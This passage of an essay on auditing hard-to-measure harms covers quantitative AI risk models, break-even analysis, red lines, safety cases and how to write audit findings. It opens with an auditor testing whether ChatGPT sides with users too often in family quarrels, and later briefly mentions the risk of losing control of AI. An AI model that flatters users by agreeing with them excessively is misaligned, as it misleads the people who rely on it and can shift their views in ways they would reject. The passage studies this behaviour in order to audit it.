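The rules already mention chat functions built on language models. The auditor should first examine the company's controls, then choose tests based on how strong they are. For the family quarrels, the auditor could ask how OpenAI monitors excessive agreement with users, then run several hundred simulated quarrels and have independent readers judge the replies. But the auditor would receive OpenAI's own benchmarks before starting. If the Commission opened an investigation into these duties in the meantime, an auditor who followed the industry's guidance would probably give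 no conclusion on them.

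## Whether to put a number on the harm, and how to decide without one

Suppose the auditor runs the simulated quarrels, and independent readers agree that ChatGPT takes the user's side too often. Someone at OpenAI then has to decide how much to spend on fixing this, and how many users to disappoint, since some enjoy having ChatGPT side with them. Even a rough estimate of the harm would help. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that such estimates make sense, but people who share that doubt still have to make the decision.

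### What a number adds

One argument for putting a number on a harm is that a definite estimate can be shown to be wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a forecast containing the word "significantly" is hard to disprove. Almost any later figure will fit a forecast that AI will significantly increase the damage from cyberattacks, but if forecasters predict a tenfold increase and the damage stays level, they have to look for their mistake.

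Numbers also allow thresholds that outsiders can check. Under a US aviation rule that Murray and colleagues cite, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies rarely commit to anything so definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and scored all of them below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that if a company states its tolerance explicitly, outsiders can see when it lowers its standards. Both papers come from SaferAI, an organisation that develops risk-modelling methods, and the reviewers used a scoring framework that one of them helped to write. But the reviewers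 also allow for qualitative conditions, as long as someone can check them.

Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two colleagues who both call a risk "moderate" may have 2% and 30% in mind and never discover it. Song and colleagues add in the *Singapore Consensus* that more precise risk assessment would reduce the need for large safety margins.

### How far risk models reach

Murray and colleagues build their risk models in six steps. They choose representative scenarios, break each into stages, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how much an AI with a given score would change each stage. Finally, they combine the answers by simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from the ranges the experts gave.

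For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is

$$50\times20\times0.02\times\$1\text{ million}=\$20\text{ million}.$$

If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the damage triples to $60 million. In this model, the extra attempts contribute more than the extra skill, which helps defenders decide what to work on.

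Murray and colleagues want the method to cover harmful manipulation, which would include some harms to values, but so far they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. In one check, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer in one field. They don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The slow loss of variety in a culture seems to be such a risk.

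*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. It has a narrower scope, covering cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and parts of the risk of losing control of AI, but not algorithmic bias. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note that people who model cyberattacks can use an established catalogue of attackers' methods, while nothing similar exists for harmful manipulation.

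An auditor could still build a simple model of the quarrels. Suppose a chatbot has a million regular users, of whom 10% often bring it their quarrels. Within a year, 5% of those become measurably less forgiving because of its answers, and 40% of these would reject the way they had changed. That gives

$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.10\times0.05\times0.40=2{,}000$$

people harmed. If each of the three percentages could be half or double the estimate, the result could be anywhere from 250 to 16,000. In the cyberattack model, the next step would be to multiply by the damage per case, but nobody has a unit for a year of forgiving less readily. The auditor can stop at the number of people. It would be enough to compare two versions of the chatbot, and the range shows which percentage most needs a better study. It would be less useful for the loss of a dialect, because that loss is more than the sum of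 what each speaker loses.

Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised problems that apply here too. Most risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Adding detail to a model when the data are poor can also make it seem more accurate than it is. Jackson and colleagues worry most about validation, since the catastrophes in their models haven't happened. The quarrel estimate is easier to validate because quarrels happen every day, so someone could follow a sample of users and find out whether 5% was about right.

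Their report suggests building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the damage but rank the remedies in the same order, a decision-maker may know enough to choose one. But agreement is weak evidence when all the models share a mistaken assumption, for example that users who stop bringing their quarrels have not been harmed.

### Four objections to a common scale

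Most critics of quantification accept that people can count things. They object to putting different values on one scale, such as money.

The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes values that are *incommensurable*, meaning no common unit measures them, from values that are *incomparable*, meaning nobody can compare them at all. Suppose the housing office can either write letters in applicants' own dialect or decide cases a week sooner, and neither option seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as deciding an hour sooner, would make it the better option, but often it doesn't seem to. Chang concludes that such options can be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable but neither better nor equal. If Chang is right, scoring each option with a single number is a mistake, because two numbers must either be equal or differ in size. Other philosophers reply that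 people in this position just don't know which option is better, or that "better" is too vague to settle the case.

Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, gives a practical answer to the complaint that pricing ignores the differences between values. Human goods differ in kind, but a government that protects one spends a definite amount on it, whether or not anyone calculates how much. People also spend money on safety, leisure and their children without thinking that these are all the same kind of thing. This doesn't refute Chang, because spending €2 million on dignity shows what a government chose, but it doesn't show that the dignity was worth more than €2 million.

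In *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) would also price the loss people suffer when something violates their moral commitments, by finding out what those people would pay to avoid it. Posner and Sunstein accept that preventing this loss isn't the main reason to protect moral values. The method also works badly for harms to values, because someone whose values have already changed may no longer want to pay anything to protect the old ones.

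In 1998, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens argued that putting things on a common scale changes how people understand and treat them. Espeland had studied the plan for the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. Many residents considered the land part of who they were and objected to treating it as something money could replace. Sunstein accepts a similar point about private life. Someone who carefully priced a last holiday with a dying spouse would be thinking about the spouse in a way that conflicts with love.

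Refusing to price the land doesn't necessarily protect it, because planners may then treat it as worth nothing. An auditor can avoid both imposing a price and implying that the land is worthless by counting only what the people concerned agree to have counted, such as the number of homes, and reporting their refusal to price the rest as a finding.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in 1995 that officials often turn to numbers because outsiders don't trust their judgement. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit rules stricter as rival agencies and other opponents challenged its projects. A number can make a decision look impartial without making it better. But outsiders' distrust is often reasonable. A refused applicant has no particular reason to trust the housing office's judgement, and a published calculation at least gives the applicant something to dispute.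 This argument for using numbers applies only when outsiders can repeat the calculation, so the Dutch State couldn't have used it to defend SyRI, whose model was secret.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in 1997 that organisations reshape themselves to be easy to audit, and that auditors end up checking the paperwork instead of the work. The first audits under the Digital Services Act fit this description well. Dropping the numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because a company can also turn a community consultation into a ritual that produces minutes and signatures but doesn't influence the product. Auditors would do better to collect some of the evidence themselves, for instance by telephoning refused applicants whom the office didn't choose.

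These objections are much stronger against a single total than against a count of the people affected. Officials can decide without a total in at least four ways.

### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, officials work out how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to justify a known cost. They then judge whether the benefit is likely to be that large, which can be much easier than estimating its size.

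The US Justice Department did this in 2010 for new rules on disability access. One requirement was for more space beside the toilet in single-user toilet rooms, so that wheelchair users could move across from the side, often without anyone's help. The department could price some of the benefits, but not safety, independence and the avoidance of humiliation. For rooms with doors that open outwards, the cost exceeded the priced benefits by $32.6 million a year. The department expected people with the relevant disabilities to use these rooms 677 million times a year, so the unpriced benefits had to be worth

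$$\frac{\$32.6\text{ million}}{677\text{ million}}\approx\$0.048,$$

or just under 5 cents per use. For rooms with doors that open inwards, the shortfall was $19.14 million a year for only 8.7 million uses, or about $2.20 each.

Almost everyone would agree that using a toilet without help is worth 5 cents. The second figure, $2.20, is more debatable, although many people would pay that too. The department kept both requirements.

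The result also depends on the denominator. In a separate calculation for the inward-opening doors, the department divided the shortfall by visits to buildings with such rooms and got 2 cents per visit. The shortfall came to 6 cents per person a year when spread over the whole US population. An opponent could instead quote the total shortfall of $266 million. An auditor should therefore report the total, choose the denominator before doing the calculation, and explain who is supposed to benefit.

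Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 headed the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends three ways to make break-even analysis more than a hunch. Officials can look for a lower or upper limit on the benefit. They can compare it with something that already has a price. If neither is possible, they can at least state the conditions under which the benefit would justify the cost.

One example of this comparison is a US rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, its costs exceeded its priced benefits by at least $200 million. US officials at the time valued a *statistical life* at about $9 million, based on what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of death. A $200 million shortfall therefore equals about 22 statistical lives. A reader can then ask whether the unpriced benefits, which included sparing parents the anguish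 of having killed their own child while reversing, were worth that much.

Farber (2014), replying to Sunstein in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that such comparisons are sound. The $9 million reflects the extra pay that workers want for slightly riskier jobs, which has little to do with what a society would give up for equal access. Farber also doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can reliably set limits on it, since they tend to overlook small chances of disaster. If officials are going to rely on intuition, Farber sees no reason to prefer theirs to a bus driver's, and suggests that a careful survey of the public might be better.

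The department's later rule on rape in prisons shows two more difficulties. Its analysts had valued a forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. Farber calculates that, on these figures, a worker would accept a 1% chance of rape each year for about $4,000 in extra pay, and sees no reason to believe this. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark* calls the decision to apply cost-benefit analysis to rape "bizarre and unfortunate". The rule also passed its break-even test so easily that several commenters asked for stricter standards. The department refused, and Farber thinks the method made refusing easier because it compares the proposed rule only with doing nothing.

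Now suppose that a national benefits agency makes 400,000 decisions a year with a model. It is considering a right of appeal to a human officer, which would cost €2 million a year. The appeal has to be worth

$$\frac{€2{,}000{,}000}{400{,}000}=€5$$

per person to break even, if each decision concerns a different person. That is the right figure if everyone benefits from knowing that a person will listen if something goes wrong. If only the 16,000 people who appeal benefit, it has to be worth €125 to each of them. If all that matters is the 4,800 wrong refusals that officers correct, each correction has to be worth about €417.

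The agency should subtract any benefits it can price. If appeals save €500,000 a year in court costs, the unpriced part falls to €1.5 million, or €3.75 per person. The agency shouldn't subtract the benefits it pays to people who win, because it loses what they gain. It can also consider cheaper options, which avoids the all-or-nothing choice that Farber criticises. If a telephone line where staff explain refusals would cost €400,000, or €1 per person, the agency can ask whether a full appeal is worth €4 more per person than an explanation.

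This calculation doesn't show whether being heard is worth €5. Someone has to judge that, and the agency could ask a citizens' jury, with places reserved for claimants. The jurors might find this question easier than what dignity is worth. They should also know how the harm is distributed, because an average of €5 could include a few families who lose their homes. If the law entitles people to a human review, as EU data protection law does for some fully automated decisions, the agency has to provide it whatever the calculation shows.

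### Red lines

A red line is a condition under which an organisation must stop, whatever the benefits. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. Sunstein accepts that some limits, such as the ban on torture, may be absolute, but argues that trade-offs are unavoidable in most regulation, even when it concerns life or discrimination.

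Red lines work better for conduct than for outcomes. A benefits agency cannot guarantee that its letters will never mislead anyone, but it can promise that no letter will give a reason different from the one in the file. An auditor could check this without putting a number on the value of an honest reason. If the auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen letters and finds no violation, the true violation rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a clean sample would occur only about 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000}\approx0.05$). A single violation would show that the agency had broken its promise.

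Gradual harms are harder to prevent in this way, because no single letter or conversation is clearly unacceptable. Farber describes *safe minimum standards*, which rule out options known to be dangerous when damage may suddenly get much worse at some unknown point. The decline of a dialect may have such a point, because a dialect is very hard to revive once parents stop speaking it to their children. A school authority using an AI tutor could agree with local speakers to suspend the tutor if three of ten families on a panel report that their children have started avoiding the dialect at home. Choosing three instead of four is somewhat arbitrary, and the children may be avoiding the dialect for reasons unrelated to the tutor. But if everyone agrees on the number beforehand, the authority can't explain the result away later.

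A company can also weaken its own red lines. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that several measured their risks relative to their competitors'. If every company in an industry measures risk this way, standards can fall without any company appearing to break a promise.

### Comparing options without a total

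When no option crosses a red line, the agency can list how each option performs on each criterion, in whatever units suit that criterion. Suppose it has the following results.

| Option | Extra cost a year | Uncorrected wrong refusals per 1,000 decisions | Refused claimants who can state the real reason | Panel members who find the letters demeaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as it is | None | 30 | 40% | 7 of 12 |
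| Model with rewritten letters | €0.1 million | 30 | 70% | 2 of 12 |
| Model with human appeal | €2 million | 18 | 40% | 7 of 12 |
| Caseworkers without a model | €6 million | 32 | 65% | 3 of 12 |

The rewritten letters do better than the caseworkers on all four criteria, so the agency can rule out the caseworkers without deciding how much any criterion matters. This conclusion depends on the list of criteria, though. Someone who believes that only a person should decide whether a family gets help would say the table leaves out the most important criterion. The differences also have to be larger than chance could easily produce, and the difference between 30 and 32 may not be.

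The agency could also rewrite the letters and add the appeal, an option nobody proposed. That would cost €2.1 million and should give the best result in each of the table's other columns. The agency then has to decide whether correcting 4,800 more wrong refusals a year is worth the extra €2 million, which is a much narrower question than how to value legitimacy.

It could then weight the criteria and add them up, but the choice of weights would determine the result, as it did when assessors multiplied ordinal grades. If Chang is right about parity, there may be no correct weights. The responsible official would have to choose between the remaining options and publish the reasons, so that others could object to them.

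### A structured argument

In safety engineering, a *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An auditor can use the same format for other claims. Suppose the agency claims that people who are wrongly refused can get the decision changed. The auditor breaks this into four smaller claims and looks for evidence of each.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
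|---|---|
| The letter gives the real reason | A comparison of letters with case files |
| Claimants understand it | Interviews in which claimants explain the reason in their own words |
| They can appeal in time | Records of how long an appeal takes to prepare, including for people who need an interpreter |
| Officers correct mistakes | An independent second decision on a sample of appeals |

If one of the claims has no evidence, the gap is easy to see. The format also shows how quickly small doubts add up. If the auditor is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is

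$$0.95^4\approx81\%.$$

To be 95% confident in the main claim, the auditor would need almost 99% confidence in each of the smaller ones. Murray and colleagues discuss this difficulty and caution that the calculation assumes the smaller claims are independent, which is often false. The arithmetic is a useful warning, but an auditor who can't justify 95% confidence in each smaller claim shouldn't report 81% confidence in the main one.

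Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk. An argument about appeals could be sound and still omit that the letters are erasing a dialect. People who write a safety case for their own system also tend to choose favourable evidence. The agency could therefore pay someone else to write the best case against the claim, and publish it next to the original with a reply.

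### Writing the finding

Whichever method the office uses, the auditor has to write the finding so that readers can tell the measurements from the judgements. The example below uses the housing office's earlier trial of plain and reassuring refusal letters.

| Part of the finding | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The reassuring letter discourages wrongly refused applicants from appealing. By continuing to use it, the office weakens its right to decide these cases. |
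| Evidence | A randomised trial of 2,000 letters, an independent review of every refusal, a survey and 14 interviews. The reassuring letter lowered the appeal rate among wrongly refused applicants by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32). |
| Disagreement | Applicants rated the reassuring letter as fairer. We give the rating less weight because many of them didn't know that their refusal was wrong. |
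| Confidence | High that the letter reduces appeals at this office. Low for Somali speakers, since only nine took part. The statement about the right to decide is a legal and moral judgement, so we give no confidence interval for it. |
| Who judged | Two housing lawyers and five refused applicants. One lawyer disagreed because the letter does mention the right to appeal. |
| What would change the conclusion | A larger trial that finds no clear difference in appeals, or a ruling that the letter meets the duty to give reasons. |

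The confidence entry covers the factual claim and the judgement separately. If the auditor rated the whole finding "medium", readers might think the trial was weak, when the disagreement is about what the office owes applicants. The last row should describe evidence that someone could obtain, because "new information" would be too vague to hold the auditor to.

The office can act on this finding without measuring the damage to its legitimacy. Going back to the plain letter costs almost nothing, so even a small harm would justify it. If the remedy were expensive, putting a price on the harm would matter more, and the office could use a break-even analysis.

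Some harms will still have no evidence beyond a plausible worry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allows for this in its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Under the *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should document risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured", consider how to track risks for which no metrics exist yet, and examine non-monetary costs. NIST is revising this first version, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page (2023), so the wording may change.

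Other guidance from the institute encourages a common scale. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on technology risk, published in October 2026 and open for comment until 7 December. The draft is meant to help organisations describe these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. Executives who rank risks this way could easily overlook one that has only a written description. A public body might still be able to record harm to its legitimacy under "mission".

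A risk register should distinguish between harms an organization has chosen not to measure and harms it cannot measure. If the housing office has decided not to study whether its letters are changing how young Somali speakers write, the entry should give the cost of the study and the name of the person who turned it down. If nobody can agree on what would count as a loss, the entry should describe the competing views, say who holds them, and set a date for asking the speakers again. Until then, the office could keep the old letter templates to compare with the new ones.
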